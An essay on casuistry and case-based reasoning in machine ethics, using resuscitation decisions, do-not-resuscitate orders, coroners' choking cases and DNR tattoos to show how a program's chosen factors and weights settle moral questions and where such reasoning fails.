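# Casuistry in machine ethics: reasoning from past cases in clinical decisions, and where it fails

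## Casuistry, resuscitation orders and case-based reasoning

Casuistry is a way of deciding a moral case by comparing it with cases whose answers people already accept. A doctor deciding whether to honour a patient's refusal of treatment can ask how this patient resembles patients whose refusals any doctor ought to honour, and how he differs from them. The method has a long history in religion and law, and hospital ethicists took it up again in the late twentieth century. It resembles case-based reasoning, a computing technique that solves a new problem by retrieving and adapting the solution to an old one. Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build moral reasoning into computer programs, have borrowed from both.

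### Jonsen's three steps

According to Tallmon's *Casuistry* (2001), the early casuists set penances for sins and wrote judgments on cases of conscience without ever explaining their method. Albert Jonsen, an American ethicist who taught clinicians, explained it in a 1991 article, dividing it into three steps: morphology, taxonomy and kinetics.

A hypothetical patient can illustrate all three. Dialysis is keeping a seventy-year-old man with kidney failure alive. He is competent, meaning that he understands his situation and can weigh his choice. He tells his doctors that he wants to stop dialysis, knowing that he will die within weeks if he does.

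Morphology means laying out the case. Jonsen describes a case as circumstances surrounding a centre of maxims, which are short moral rules such as "do no harm". A dilemma is a conflict between maxims, in this case between "respect a competent refusal" and "preserve life where treatment can preserve it". To find the conflict, Jonsen has clinicians go through four headings: medical indications (what the treatment can do for this patient), patient preferences, quality of life, and context, which includes social and economic factors outside the patient. Medical students learn these headings as the "four boxes", and the University of Washington's *Summary of Methodology* compares the exercise to the routine history and physical examination. Each heading raises further questions. Under preferences, clinicians must ask what the man wants, but also whether he understands what stopping means and whether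 anyone is pressuring him.

Taxonomy places the case in a series that starts with a paradigm case, one whose right answer is so widely accepted that people judge other cases by their likeness to it. For the dialysis patient, the paradigm might be a well-informed adult who calmly and repeatedly refuses an operation. Next come patients who refuse one day and consent the next, then patients who refuse during a severe depression, and later a delirious patient who shouts "no" and pulls out a drip. Jonsen's own series, about life support, starts with patients who are dead by brain criteria, since nobody has a duty to treat a dead body, and runs through the persistent vegetative state to diminished mental capacity. Almost everyone agrees about the first cases, but agreement declines further along the series.

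Kinetics is the movement of the verdict along that series. Jonsen compares it to one billiard ball setting another in motion. The certainty of the paradigm case carries over to the case next to it, with more or less force depending on the differences. The dialysis patient stands close to the paradigm, so the presumption that doctors should honour his refusal carries over almost fully. A change in his circumstances can alter the verdict even though the maxims stay the same. Suppose that on the day he asks to stop, he has a high fever and can't say what month it is. The maxim about competent refusals no longer governs, because his competence is in doubt, and the doctors should treat the fever, continue the dialysis and ask him again. Or suppose he is lucid but wants to stop because his daughter can no longer drive him to the clinic. He is still competent, but his objection is to the journey,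 so someone should look for a driver before the doctors stop the dialysis.

Jonsen also allowed for the reverse, in which unprecedented circumstances make a marginal case a paradigm. So the series is never finished, and its maxims never become laws. Tallmon quotes a definition from Jonsen's earlier book, in which the maxims are "general but not universal or invariable" and hold with certainty only in typical conditions.

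### Rise, disgrace and revival

Casuistry flourished between 1550 and 1650 (Tallmon puts its golden age earlier, in the late Middle Ages), when it was used above all by Jesuit priests hearing confessions. Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician and a religious opponent of the Jesuits, attacked it in his *Provincial Letters* of 1656–57. He charged that confessors bent their reasoning to suit rich donors, who could sin, confess, give generously and come back to confess the same sin again. The attack did lasting damage to casuistry's reputation, and by the middle of the eighteenth century the word meant clever reasoning to a false conclusion, as it often still does. Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin tried to rescue the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), arguing that the fault lay in its misuse. They had in mind the clinician who has to reach a defensible decision about a patient.

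### Principles, theories and cases

That clinician has more likely learned principlism, the approach of the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which uses four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm) and justice. The American Heart Association's *Part 3* (2025), the ethics chapter of its resuscitation guidelines, calls principlism the predominant framework in medical ethics. *Introduction to Casuistry and Its Use in Clinical Ethics* (Doležal, 2022) describes casuistry as widespread too, though writers often contrast it with the dominant approach.

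None of the four principles outranks the others. Each imposes a prima facie duty, which holds unless an equal or weightier duty conflicts with it in a particular case. Lysdahl, Oortwijn and colleagues (2016), in *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions*, describe how to reach a decision from these principles. The user first specifies what each one requires in the case, such as what autonomy requires for a man who wants to stop dialysis, and then balances them against one another. Critics object that the framework includes no method for balancing the principles, and the American Heart Association repeats this objection.

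Deduction from a single theory avoids that trouble because it starts from only one basic principle. A utilitarian derives every other principle from the requirement to maximise overall benefit. *Ethical issues in epidemiologic research and public health practice* (Coughlin, 2006) gives this requirement as a strong justification for compulsory childhood vaccination. Jonsen and Toulmin thought deduction was the wrong model for ethics. A deduction fails if any one step is wrong, whereas they held that moral arguments get their strength from many considerations lying side by side, "like strands to a rope".

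Casuistry and principlism overlap, since "do no harm" can serve as a maxim in one and a principle in the other. A principlist starts from the four principles and applies them to the patient, while a casuist is most confident about the paradigm case and trusts the maxim because it fits that case. Lysdahl and colleagues rated six approaches for use in health technology assessment, the official appraisal of new treatments, against five features of complex interventions. They rated both principlism and casuistry "hardly applicable" on four of the five, including uncertain outcomes, and "fairly applicable" on conflicts of values. These ratings are their own judgments, based on the literature and their experience, and concern policy rather than bedside decisions. They also worry that in casuistry a handy analogue can make a situation look simpler than it is, and this can happen at the bedside too.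 Other critics charge that casuistry inherits the biases of the culture that supplied its paradigms, or that it offers no guidance on a truly new question.

### Resuscitation, and who decides

Resuscitation leaves less time for weighing cases than almost any other clinical decision. When a heart stops, cardiopulmonary resuscitation (chest compressions and assisted breathing, with electric shocks for some heart rhythms) has to begin at once, and the patient can't say whether he wants it. The American Heart Association counts more than 350,000 cardiac arrests a year outside hospital in the United States and nearly 300,000 inside. Ambulance crews attempt resuscitation in about half of the arrests outside hospital.

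Most resuscitation attempts fail. Survival after a cardiac arrest in hospital has levelled off at around 25%, according to the physicians Nathani and Girotra. For arrests outside hospital, 18.4% of patients in the 2024 hospital figures from CARES (2025), an American registry, left hospital alive. Those figures exclude patients who never reached a hospital, so the rate for all attempts must be lower. In the most favourable group, where a bystander saw the collapse and the patient had a heart rhythm that a shock can correct, about 33% survived to discharge in CARES data for the same year. An attempt can also do harm, from physical injury to survival in a condition the patient would have found unacceptable, and some people decide in advance that they don't want one.

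People can record a decision about resuscitation in more than one way. A DNR (do not resuscitate) order, called DNACPR in the United Kingdom, is a medical order not to attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation. It does not rule out other care, but the American Heart Association reports that some patients hesitate to complete one because they wrongly fear losing comfort measures. An advance directive is a person's own statement, made while competent, of the treatment they want or refuse if they lose capacity. It may also, or instead, name a surrogate to decide for them. The association prefers a third document, the POLST form (portable orders for life-sustaining treatment), which translates a patient's wishes into medical orders and is signed by a clinician and by the patient or surrogate. In one population study the association cites, ambulance crews found DNR orders at about 10% of cardiac arrests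 outside hospital, and some of those patients received full resuscitation anyway because the family objected or the document turned up late.

Doctors defer to a competent patient's own decision. For patients who have lost capacity, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the orthodox order of consultation:

1. If there is an advance directive with instructions in it, follow it.
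2. If there is none, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, choosing what this patient would have chosen, on the evidence of past decisions and values.
3. If that evidence is missing, or the patient was never competent, the surrogate falls back on best interests: what would be good for the patient, usually with a reasonable person as the measure.

When nobody knows the patient's wishes and there is no time to find out, clinicians generally start resuscitation and keep asking.

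Applying the three-step order takes judgment. Living wills, the directives that contain instructions, are often vague, and even with a clear one, somebody has to compare the present emergency with the kind the patient had in mind. Philosophers also dispute the order itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who dreaded dementia and asked in advance that nobody prolong her life in that state. She then develops dementia, forgets the dread, and enjoys her garden and her music. The three-step order assumes an answer to the hard question of whether her earlier wish should still bind her doctors, but provides no argument for it.

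### The cycle of case-based reasoning

Aamodt and Plaza (1994) give the standard description of the computing technique in *Case-Based Reasoning*. In one of their examples, a patient reminds a physician of someone he treated two weeks ago. He reuses the earlier diagnosis and treatment if the resemblance lies in the important symptoms rather than in, say, hair colour. A program does the same in a cycle of four stages: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. It draws on a case base, which stores precedents with the decisions reached in them.

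The proviso about hair colour is the difficult part. A physician knows without being told that hair doesn't matter. Casuists call this kind of knowledge *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, and Tallmon counts judging something relevant as an exercise of it. *Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* argues that such wisdom also requires attention to the goods at stake, and that people who disagree about those goods are unlikely to reach consensus by studying cases. A program has no practical wisdom, so a programmer must write down whatever the casuist leaves to trained judgment, or find a way for the program to learn it.

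Retrieval covers morphology and taxonomy. The program first identifies the features that describe the new problem, then searches for stored cases that match, and selects the best. In ethics the useful features are factors, meaning recorded features that count for or against a decision. Some programs match on surface features alone. Others use general knowledge of the field to explain why two cases are alike, or give each feature a weight. Weights matter more than one might expect. Suppose a stored refusal has five factors: the patient understands the choice, nobody is pressing him, the treatment would prolong his life, he will soon die without it, and he has refused more than once. A new patient matches on all of them except understanding, because he is delirious. A simple measure of similarity divides the weight of the matching factors by the weight of all the factors. With equal weights,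 that gives 4/5, or 0.8. With a weight of 6 on understanding and 1 on each of the rest, it gives 4/10, or 0.4. If the program accepts any precedent above 0.7, it will honour the delirious man's refusal under the equal weights, and under the unequal ones it will find no precedent at all. (The numbers are invented, but any program of this kind needs some such numbers, or a rule that does their work.)

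Reuse corresponds to kinetics. In the easiest tasks, the program ignores the remaining differences and copies the old solution. Otherwise it adapts that solution, either by applying rules keyed to the differences between the cases or by replaying the reasoning that produced it. A casuist who learns that the dialysis patient has a fever sees at once that "stop" should become "treat the fever and ask again", but the program needs a rule to make that change. Logicians who study legal reasoning have worked out formal rules for when a precedent binds a later decision, and these can handle part of the adaptation.

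Revision tests the proposed answer and repairs it if it fails. This partly overlaps with kinetics, where a casuist checks whether a verdict still holds when the circumstances change. But Aamodt and Plaza point out that the test usually happens outside the program, when somebody applies the solution in the real world or asks a teacher. In medicine the result of a treatment may take months to arrive, and until then the program should mark the case as unevaluated. A moral verdict is harder to test, because there may be no result to wait for. If the dialysis patient stops treatment and dies, his death doesn't show that the doctors were wrong to let him stop. The program must then rely on a teacher, and somebody has to decide who has the authority to be one. Jonsen's scheme has no separate step for this and assumes an experienced casuist.

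Retention adds the solved case to the case base, much as a decided case joins the casuist's series and may in time become a paradigm. The programmer must choose what the program keeps (the features and the verdict, perhaps also the justification and the failures) and how to index the case so that the program retrieves it for the right patients. Many programs also give more weight at this stage to the features that led to a useful precedent. If revision misses a bad verdict, the program stores it with the same standing as a good one, and the next patient who resembles that one will get the same treatment.

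## A do-not-resuscitate order and two tattoos

A hospital that wanted a program to advise on resuscitation could begin by writing out a few cases by hand. Take a woman with advanced heart failure and a DNR order. Her failing heart eventually stops, and the nurse who finds her does not start compressions. Doctors write such orders for exactly this situation, and almost nobody would dispute the nurse's decision. To store the case, though, a programmer has to choose which facts about the woman to keep. Suppose he keeps the answers to five yes/no questions:

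1. *Valid order.* Does the patient have a properly completed DNR order?
2. *Expected illness.* Did the heart stop because of the illness that the doctor and patient had in mind when they made the order?
3. *Family confirms.* Does the family agree that the order reflects the patient's wishes?
4. *Sudden reversible cause.* Did something sudden stop the heart, something that treatment might reverse?
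5. *Revoked.* Has the patient taken the order back?

With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the woman becomes 11000. Two more precedents complete a very small case base.

| Precedent | Valid order | Expected illness | Family confirms | Sudden reversible cause | Revoked | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | withhold CPR |
| C2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | attempt CPR |
| C3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | attempt CPR |

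In C2 the order is still in the file, but that morning the patient told a nurse he had changed his mind. In C3 nobody knows anything relevant to the decision, so the staff start CPR. British doctors and nurses should do this under *Decisions relating to cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2016), which the Resuscitation Council (UK) issued jointly with two professional bodies, the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of Nursing (RCN).

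### Two ways to use a precedent

The simplest method is to find the nearest precedent. The program counts the factors on which the new patient differs from each stored case and copies the decision from the case with the fewest differences. For example, suppose a man with a valid order is dying of the expected illness, and his daughter confirms that he wanted the order. His code is 11100. He differs from C1 only in the daughter's confirmation, a distance of one, and from C2 and C3 on three factors each. The program therefore copies the decision from C1, which is to withhold CPR.

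The other method comes from law. A court that has ruled for a plaintiff with a weak case ought to rule for a later plaintiff with a stronger one. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*, and the philosopher John Horty turned it into a formal rule called the result model. As *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) summarises it, a precedent forces its outcome on a new case if every difference between the two leaves the new case at least as strong for that outcome. To apply the rule, the program also needs a record of which outcome each factor favours. A valid order, an expected illness and a family's confirmation favour withholding CPR, while a sudden reversible cause and a revocation favour attempting it.

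*When Precedents Clash* (2024) states the condition in terms of sets. Let P be the factors in the precedent that favour its outcome, and Q the factors in it that count against. Let P′ and Q′ be the same two sets for the new patient, still sorted by the precedent's outcome. The precedent binds when

P ⊆ P′ and Q′ ⊆ Q.

So the new patient must have all the factors that favoured the old decision, and no further factors against it. In C1, the factors in favour (P) are the valid order and the expected illness, and there are none against (Q is empty). The man with the confirming daughter has both factors in P, his daughter's confirmation as a third, and none against, so C1 binds and the two methods agree.

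The three precedents don't settle every code. Five yes/no factors allow 32 codes, though a few would hardly occur. The a fortiori rule settles eight of them. The nearest-precedent method settles those eight the same way and eight more, and the other sixteen are ties between withholding and attempting resuscitation.

The extra caution of the a fortiori rule is good for some patients and not for others. Suppose a man has a do-not-resuscitate order because of throat cancer, and his heart stops after the breathing tube in his neck gets blocked. A coder might well record both the expected illness and a sudden reversible cause, which gives 11010. C1 is only one step away, so the nearest-precedent method would withhold CPR from a man whom staff might save by clearing a tube. The a fortiori rule leaves his case open, because he has a factor in favor of CPR that C1 lacked. Now suppose a woman has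 torn up her order, but her son, who doesn't know this, confirms it (10101). The nearest precedent is C2, which gives "attempt", and that is surely right. The a fortiori rule leaves her case open too, because it counts the son's mistaken word as a further reason to withhold CPR and has no way to discount a factor too weak to matter.

### A patient with an order chokes on food

A woman with a valid do-not-resuscitate order chokes on her lunch and her heart stops. The arrest is unrelated to her illness, no relative is there, and she never revoked the order. The case is coded 10010.

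She is two steps from each precedent, so counting steps gives no answer. She differs from C1 in the expected illness and the reversible cause, from C2 in the reversible cause and the revocation, and from C3 in the order and the reversible cause. Looking for a binding precedent gives no answer either. C1 doesn't bind because her arrest had a reversible cause and didn't come from the expected illness. C2 doesn't bind because she revoked nothing, and C3 doesn't because she has an order.

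A programmer who wants one can give the factors unequal weights.

| Weights | Distance to C1 (withhold) | Distance to C2 (attempt) | Distance to C3 (attempt) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 2 | 2 | 2 | none |
| Expected illness doubled | 3 | 2 | 2 | attempt |
| Valid order and revocation doubled | 2 | 3 | 3 | withhold |
| Sudden reversible cause doubled | 3 | 3 | 3 | none |

Both weightings that produce an answer are defensible. Someone who thinks an order matters mainly in the circumstances its makers had in mind could reasonably double the weight of the expected illness. Doubling the weights of the order and the revocation makes sense if the patient's word, given or withdrawn, counts most. Choosing between these weightings is the moral question about the choking patient, so the programmer who sets the weights settles that question, possibly without noticing.

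The last row is odder, because the weight on a sudden reversible cause can't change the verdict. None of the three precedents involved such a cause, so the choking patient differs from all of them on that factor, and any weight on it lengthens all three distances equally. Any doctor would mention this factor first, yet under every possible set of weights, the woman who choked gets the same verdict as a woman with the same order who died of something unexpected and irreversible.

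A majority vote among the tied precedents would favour attempting CPR, two to one. But that result reflects only which cases the programmer happened to store. A real hospital would have many more patients like C1 on file than like C2, and with twenty like C1 in the case base, the vote would go against attempting CPR.

### The dispute over choking

Coroners in England, who investigate unexplained deaths, have reported on at least three such patients. Robert Murray was eighty, had mild dementia, and choked at breakfast in his nursing home in June 2021. Craze (2022) reported in *Regulation 28* that the ambulance service wrongly sent nobody because Murray had a DNACPR order. From the emergency call and other evidence, Craze concluded that no one involved had understood that such an order sometimes doesn't apply. This was an elementary mistake, because a DNACPR order doesn't rule out slaps on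 the back or an ambulance.

Bonita Cleary, who was seventy-five and severely frail, began to choke in October 2025 while a care assistant was feeding her pieces of crumpet. Staff tried to clear her mouth but did not start CPR. An experienced nurse told the inquest she hadn't fully realised that a patient with a DNACPR order might still need it. Wilson (2026), in *Bonita Cleary*, found that the staff should have started CPR, although it probably wouldn't have saved her. The second finding matters for the encoding because choking is generally a reversible cause, but the chance of reversing it in a very frail woman may be small, and a yes/no factor can't record that.

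Kathleen Gregory's death is the hardest of the three cases, because the people responsible defended the decision not to resuscitate her. Staff at her care home found her collapsed in bed in November 2023, apparently choking on her lunch. They sat her up and looked for an obstruction but saw none. By the time a paramedic reached her, she had no pulse. She had a ReSPECT plan, a British form on which clinicians record recommendations for emergency treatment, including whether to attempt CPR. The paramedic interpreted the plan as ruling out resuscitation even after choking, and he verified her death. Stewart (2025), in *Kathleen Gregory*, objected that this reading seemed inconsistent with the terms of the form, since the harm from choking may be reversible.

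National guidance supports him. The BMA, Resuscitation Council (UK) and RCN advise that a DNACPR decision does not override clinical judgement when an arrest has a reversible cause outside the circumstances envisaged, and choking is their first example. Resuscitation Council UK's *FAQs* are inconsistent about how strong this advice is, which matters a great deal to whoever is treating the patient. CPR "may" be appropriate after choking according to one answer, but another states that staff "can and should" attempt it.

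Beccles Medical Centre (2025), which employed the paramedic, replied that Gregory's condition had been reversible while she was choking and still had a pulse. At that stage the right treatment was back blows and abdominal thrusts. Once her pulse had gone, the only treatment left was CPR, and she had indicated on her form that she didn't want it. In the encoding, the centre thinks she was 10000, not 10010, by the time the paramedic reached her.

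This part of the reply is weak, because the national guidance lists choking among the reversible causes of cardiac arrest, which suggests that staff can still reverse it after the heart has stopped. Australian Emergency Law's *Treatment for choking or CPR* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, gives a better argument for the medical centre's conclusion. A person near the end of life may refuse CPR because of the indignity, the broken ribs, the trip to hospital and the poor odds. None of those reasons depends on what stopped the heart. She might accept back slaps, or forceps to pull the food out, and still not want chest compressions.

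If that is right, the cause of the arrest isn't a factor for such a patient. With "expected illness" and "sudden reversible cause" removed from the list, the choking patient and C1 both become 100. She then matches C1 exactly, and both methods give "withhold" without any special weights. Drawing up the list of factors therefore meant taking a side on whether the cause matters, before anyone chose a weight.

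Horty's second model, the reason model, captures some of this disagreement. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes how it stores each precedent with a reason, which is the set of favourable factors that the judge thought sufficient to outweigh all the opposing ones. The result model is the special case in which the reason contains every favourable factor. Suppose the nurse in C1 cited only the woman's valid order as her reason, not the illness. C1 would then bind for 10000, the medical centre's description of Gregory. It still wouldn't bind for 10010, the coroner's description, because nobody in C1 had to weigh an order against a reversible cause, and someone would have to do that for the first time.

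To do it well, they would need to know whose judgment the form recorded. *Treatment and care towards the end of life*, from the GMC, the British medical regulator, treats a DNACPR decision as a clinical assessment made in advance, which is not in itself legally binding. An advance decision to refuse treatment is drawn up by the patient, and in England and Wales it is legally binding if it is valid and covers the circumstances. According to Resuscitation Council UK, a professional who knowingly disregards one could face a claim for battery.

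If Gregory's form recorded a doctor's estimate that CPR would fail because of her illnesses, the estimate may not hold when the cause is food in her airway. If it recorded her own refusal of CPR whatever the cause, the refusal covers choking too. The medical centre wrote that the wish was hers, but Australian Emergency Law points out that outsiders don't know what was in the plan. A program that records only "valid order" would have the same entry in either case. The centre conceded that the form leaves room for interpretation and that its wording might need to change, and it promised to review how its clinicians had filled in her form.

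### Arrest during surgery

A patient with a DNR order may still need an operation, for instance to relieve pain. Anaesthesia can stop a frail heart, but the anaesthetist is already at the bedside and may be able to restart it. This case also has the code 10010.

The history of CPR supports attempting it here. Daniel Brauner, a geriatrician, recounts that history in his commentary in *Deciding for Others* (Lawrence and Brauner, 2009). Until 1960, cardiac resuscitation meant opening the chest and massaging the heart by hand, and surgeons did it almost exclusively in the operating room. That year a team reported that 70% of the first twenty patients to receive closed-chest compressions had survived. The team then introduced the technique to the rest of the hospital, where it was far less successful, and by 1974 doctors had developed the "order not to resuscitate" in response. A casuist could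 say that an arrest under anaesthesia is the paradigm case for CPR, and that doctors created the order for patients whose cases are furthest from it.

But a patient who dreads broken ribs and a ventilator may dread them in the operating room too. *Consent and ethics*, the Royal College of Anaesthetists' guidance on children and young people, often recommends suspending or modifying the order during the procedure, partly because ordinary anaesthesia already uses many of the drugs and techniques of resuscitation. It addresses such fears by requiring the anaesthetist to discuss the change with the patient or a proxy beforehand.

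If the patient agrees to suspend the order, his code during the operation is 00010, and C3 requires the staff to attempt CPR. If he listens to the explanation and refuses, his code is 10010, the same as Gregory's. But he has considered an arrest during this operation and refused CPR, while Gregory may never have thought about choking. The staff have much stronger reason to honor his refusal than an order made without any discussion of the event, and the five factors can't represent that difference.

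### Is obeying an order casuistry at all?

One objection to reasoning from past cases starts with the nurse in C1, who read the order and followed it without comparing her patient with earlier ones. If the order records the patient's own refusal, it binds because he had the authority to refuse, and it would bind even if no patient had ever refused anything before. A precedent governs a later patient only because his case resembles the earlier one, since the people in that case had no authority over him.

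This objection seems right for clear refusals, and a program that looked for the document and followed it would do better than one that searched for similar patients. Matching patients to past cases can do harm, because enough differences on other factors can outweigh a valid refusal.

Comparing cases becomes relevant again when nobody is sure what the refusal covers. Lawrence and Brauner discuss a fictional example from the American Medical Association's ethics journal. Mr. Abbot is seventy and has severe dementia. Years ago he wrote that if he ever became demented and could not recognise his family or friends, he would prefer that nobody try to resuscitate him. He now lives in a nursing home, where he walks in the grounds, takes part in art and music therapy and enjoys weekly visits from his family and pets. He develops pneumonia and will probably need intubation, which means putting a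 tube into his windpipe so that a machine can breathe for him. His three children know about the directive but insist that the doctors ignore it and intubate.

Ryan Lawrence, a medical student when he wrote the first commentary, asks what "resuscitate" covers. Resuscitation ranges from mild measures, such as giving fluids through a drip, to chest compressions. Intubation may not count, since many hospitals write separate orders for it. He also asks when the directive takes effect. Dementia has good days and bad days, and Mr. Abbot might have meant the first day he failed to recognise a daughter, or the time when no good days remained. Lawrence cites a real nursing-home resident whose living will had led staff to list him as DNR. After a bleed in his gut, the man told the hospital doctors that he was old but wanted the chance of treatment if his condition was treatable.

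To answer such questions, a doctor has to compare the patient's present situation with the one he had in mind when he wrote. A casuist makes the same kind of comparison, but here the paradigm case is one that Mr. Abbot imagined and can no longer describe. His present situation is very different from that case if he pictured a frightened man who no longer enjoyed anything, but it matches if he dreaded no longer recognizing his family in itself.

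The two commentators make different recommendations. Lawrence would leave the final decision to the family, although he admits that the children may be presenting their own preferences as their father's. Brauner reasons from the differences between the cases. Intubation during CPR is part of an attempt that usually fails, while planned intubation for pneumonia treats a condition from which many patients recover. He would offer intubation and antibiotics for a period that everyone agrees on in advance. If Mr. Abbot didn't improve, the doctors would remove the tube and keep him comfortable. When his heart stopped, they would regard this as dying and not attempt CPR.

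Brauner's proposal is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the meaning of one word. But it has a drawback. In a study that Lawrence cites, 40% of elderly patients who needed intensive care for severe pneumonia died, and the survivors spent more than two weeks there on average. A man with dementia might find such a stay bewildering.

The five factors would be little help with him. His heart hasn't stopped, so the questions about what stopped it can't be answered. His children oppose the directive, but "family confirms" gets a 0, the same score a man with no family would get.

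### The Miami tattoo and the poker bet

In November 2017 Gregory Holt, a critical care specialist in Miami, and three colleagues published a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* titled "An Unconscious Patient with a DNR Tattoo". Their patient was a seventy-year-old man with chronic lung disease, diabetes and an irregular heartbeat. Paramedics had brought him in unconscious, with alcohol in his blood and no identification. His chest was tattooed with the words "DO NOT RESUSCITATE", with "NOT" underlined and what appeared to be his signature beneath. According to ECRI (2017), an American patient-safety organisation, the doctors treated the possible causes of his unconsciousness but could not get him well enough to discuss what he wanted.

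The patient began to deteriorate some hours after his admission. The team initially decided not to honour the tattoo, and gave him antibiotics, intravenous fluids and drugs to raise his blood pressure. This troubled them because he had plainly gone to great lengths to make his wishes known, so they asked for an ethics consultation. The consultants advised them to honour the tattoo. According to Gizmodo's *Unconscious Patient With ‘Do Not Resuscitate’ Tattoo Causes Ethical Conundrum at Hospital*, they thought it most reasonable to infer that the tattoo expressed an authentic preference, and added that what looked like caution could also be "standing on ceremony".

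The doctors wrote a DNR order. Social workers then found the man's official out-of-hospital DNR order on file with the Florida Department of Health, according to the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *‘Do Not Resuscitate’ Tattoo Raises Ethical Issues*. He died without CPR, that evening in one account and the next day in another.

Five years earlier, doctors in San Francisco had met a man whose tattoo did not match his wishes. Cooper and Aronowitz (2012), in *DNR Tattoos*, describe a fifty-nine-year-old who came in for an amputation below the knee and had "D.N.R." on his chest. He was awake, so they asked him about it. He wanted resuscitation if his heart or breathing stopped, though not prolonged attempts. He said the tattoo was the penalty for losing a drunken poker game with other hospital workers when he was younger. The doctors suggested he have it removed, but he declined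 because he didn't think anyone would take it seriously.

Now suppose that both men are unconscious when their hearts stop, and that nobody has found any paperwork. A tattoo is not a valid order. Without an order, there is no illness that the people who made the order expected, and nothing to revoke. No family is present, and nobody has identified a sudden reversible cause, so both men are coded 00000.

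That matches C3 exactly, so the distance is zero, the a fortiori rule binds, and the program's answer is to attempt CPR, with no sign of doubt. The choking patient produced a tie, which might prompt somebody to look more closely, but the tattooed patients look like the most ordinary case on file. The program detects novelty only as a difference on some recorded factor, and it has no place to record a tattoo. A common safeguard is to make the program decline to answer when the nearest precedent is too far away, but this doesn't help when the distance is zero.

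Another weakness of the code is that a yes/no factor uses the same digit for "no" and "don't know". The Miami patient's 0 under "valid order" meant only that nobody knew of one. When the social workers found his Florida order, which had existed all along, and assuming that he was dying of the illnesses it was meant for, his code changed to 11000, which is C1, and the answer changed to "withhold". Recording "no" and "don't know" separately would be safer, because the program could then at least prompt someone to search for an order.

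An obvious fix is to add a sixth factor, an informal statement refusing resuscitation, which would cover tattoos, medallions and notes in a wallet. Each precedent gets a 0 for it, and both tattooed men become 000001. C3 is still the nearest precedent, now differing in one factor, so the nearest-precedent method still outputs "attempt". The a fortiori rule does better because the men have a factor in favour of withholding that C3 lacked. C3 therefore no longer binds, and the program reports that no precedent settles the case. But the programmer can add the factor only after somebody has thought of tattoos, and it won't cover the next unforeseen kind of case.

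The sixth factor doesn't distinguish the two men either. Suppose the hospital stores the Miami case as a precedent, with the factors 000001 and the outcome "withhold". If the poker player then arrives unconscious, his case matches exactly, and the program would let him die because of a tattoo he got for losing a bet. If the hospital also stores his case, with the decision he would have wanted, the case base contains identical facts with opposite outcomes. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* works through a similar problem with trade-secret disputes, in which two conflicting precedents require a third case to be decided both ways.

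A human reader notices differences that might help tell a sincere tattoo from an insincere one. The Miami tattoo spelled out the whole phrase, underlined "not" and included a signature, while the poker player's had only three initials. A programmer could add factors for these differences too, but two cases are very little evidence about which features of a tattoo indicate a sincere wish.

Doctors disagree about whether the Miami case should guide other decisions. *Do Not Resuscitate Tattoos* (2018), an article in ACEP Now, the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, argues that the case should not set a precedent. A tattoo has no witness or notary, and its words don't specify which treatments the person refuses. Only about half of the emergency patients in one survey understood what "do not resuscitate" means. People also change their preferences, and the article reports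 that more than half of people with tattoos come to regret them.

Some of these points count equally against paper forms. People misunderstand forms and change their minds after signing them, and Mr. Abbot's directive was no clearer about which treatments he meant. Kenneth Goodman, an ethicist who advised the Miami team and co-wrote the letter, compared the two in WGBH's *When a Tattoo Means Life or Death Literally* (2018). He argued that a man sees his tattoo whenever he looks in the mirror but may sign a form and forget to update it. Goodman thinks that if doctors take the form at face value even though the man may have changed his mind, they should do the same with the tattoo.

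That answers the worry about changed minds better than the worry about authenticity. The procedure for completing a form makes it unlikely that someone did it as a joke, but a tattoo requires no such procedure. The poker player also saw his tattoo in the mirror for years and kept it, even though it had never expressed his wishes.

The official order showed that the consultants had guessed correctly, but they gave their advice before anyone found it, so the advice has to be judged on what they knew at the time. Nancy Berlinger, a scholar at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, thinks it was sound. The center's *Nancy Berlinger in The Atlantic on Patient’s “DNR” Tattoo* reports her view that honouring the man's preferences would have been right even without the records, since papers get lost and some people don't trust them. The Miami doctors took no position on tattoos in general. Holt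 later said, in a comment carried by the public radio station WHYY, that this one had given them "more pause than help". The co-author of an editorial on the poker player's case took a similar view in GeriPal's *A DNR Tattoo*, calling such tattoos appealing but flawed as policy.

### Choosing the option that doctors can undo

The Miami team based its first decision on the principle that doctors shouldn't choose an irreversible path when they are uncertain. The fullest argument for this principle appears in ACEP Now. Medical ethicists generally regard withdrawing a life-sustaining treatment as equivalent to never having started it, so doctors who treat a man can stop if they learn that he had refused. But they can do nothing if they let him die and then learn that he wanted treatment.

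In *More on an Unconscious Patient with a DNR Tattoo*, Blumenthal, Beamer and colleagues (2018) replied that this reasoning potentially undermines all advance directives. Any patient might have changed their mind or not meant what they wrote. If that possibility were enough to override a directive, doctors would have to resuscitate the woman in C1 as well.

A rough calculation shows how much of the principle survives. Let p be the probability that the tattoo expresses the man's real wish, and s the chance that CPR would save him. Let L be the loss if he dies when he wanted to live, and H the harm of resuscitating him against his will. Attempting CPR is the better choice when

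(1 − p) × s × L > p × H.

If s is 0.2 and L is ten times H, doctors should attempt CPR as long as p is below about 0.67. If L is fifty times H, the threshold rises to about 0.91. These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about how bad each outcome is. Irreversibility is a good reason to set L high, and so to demand strong evidence before letting someone die, but it isn't a reason to ignore the evidence, which is what Blumenthal and colleagues feared. Even a very cautious doctor should withhold CPR if p is high enough.

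The value of H also needs more attention than it gets in the principle. CPR can break ribs and rupture the liver or spleen, and a patient whose heart restarts may have brain damage. Doctors can switch off a ventilator later, but they can't undo the days he spent on it or let him die the way he had asked to.

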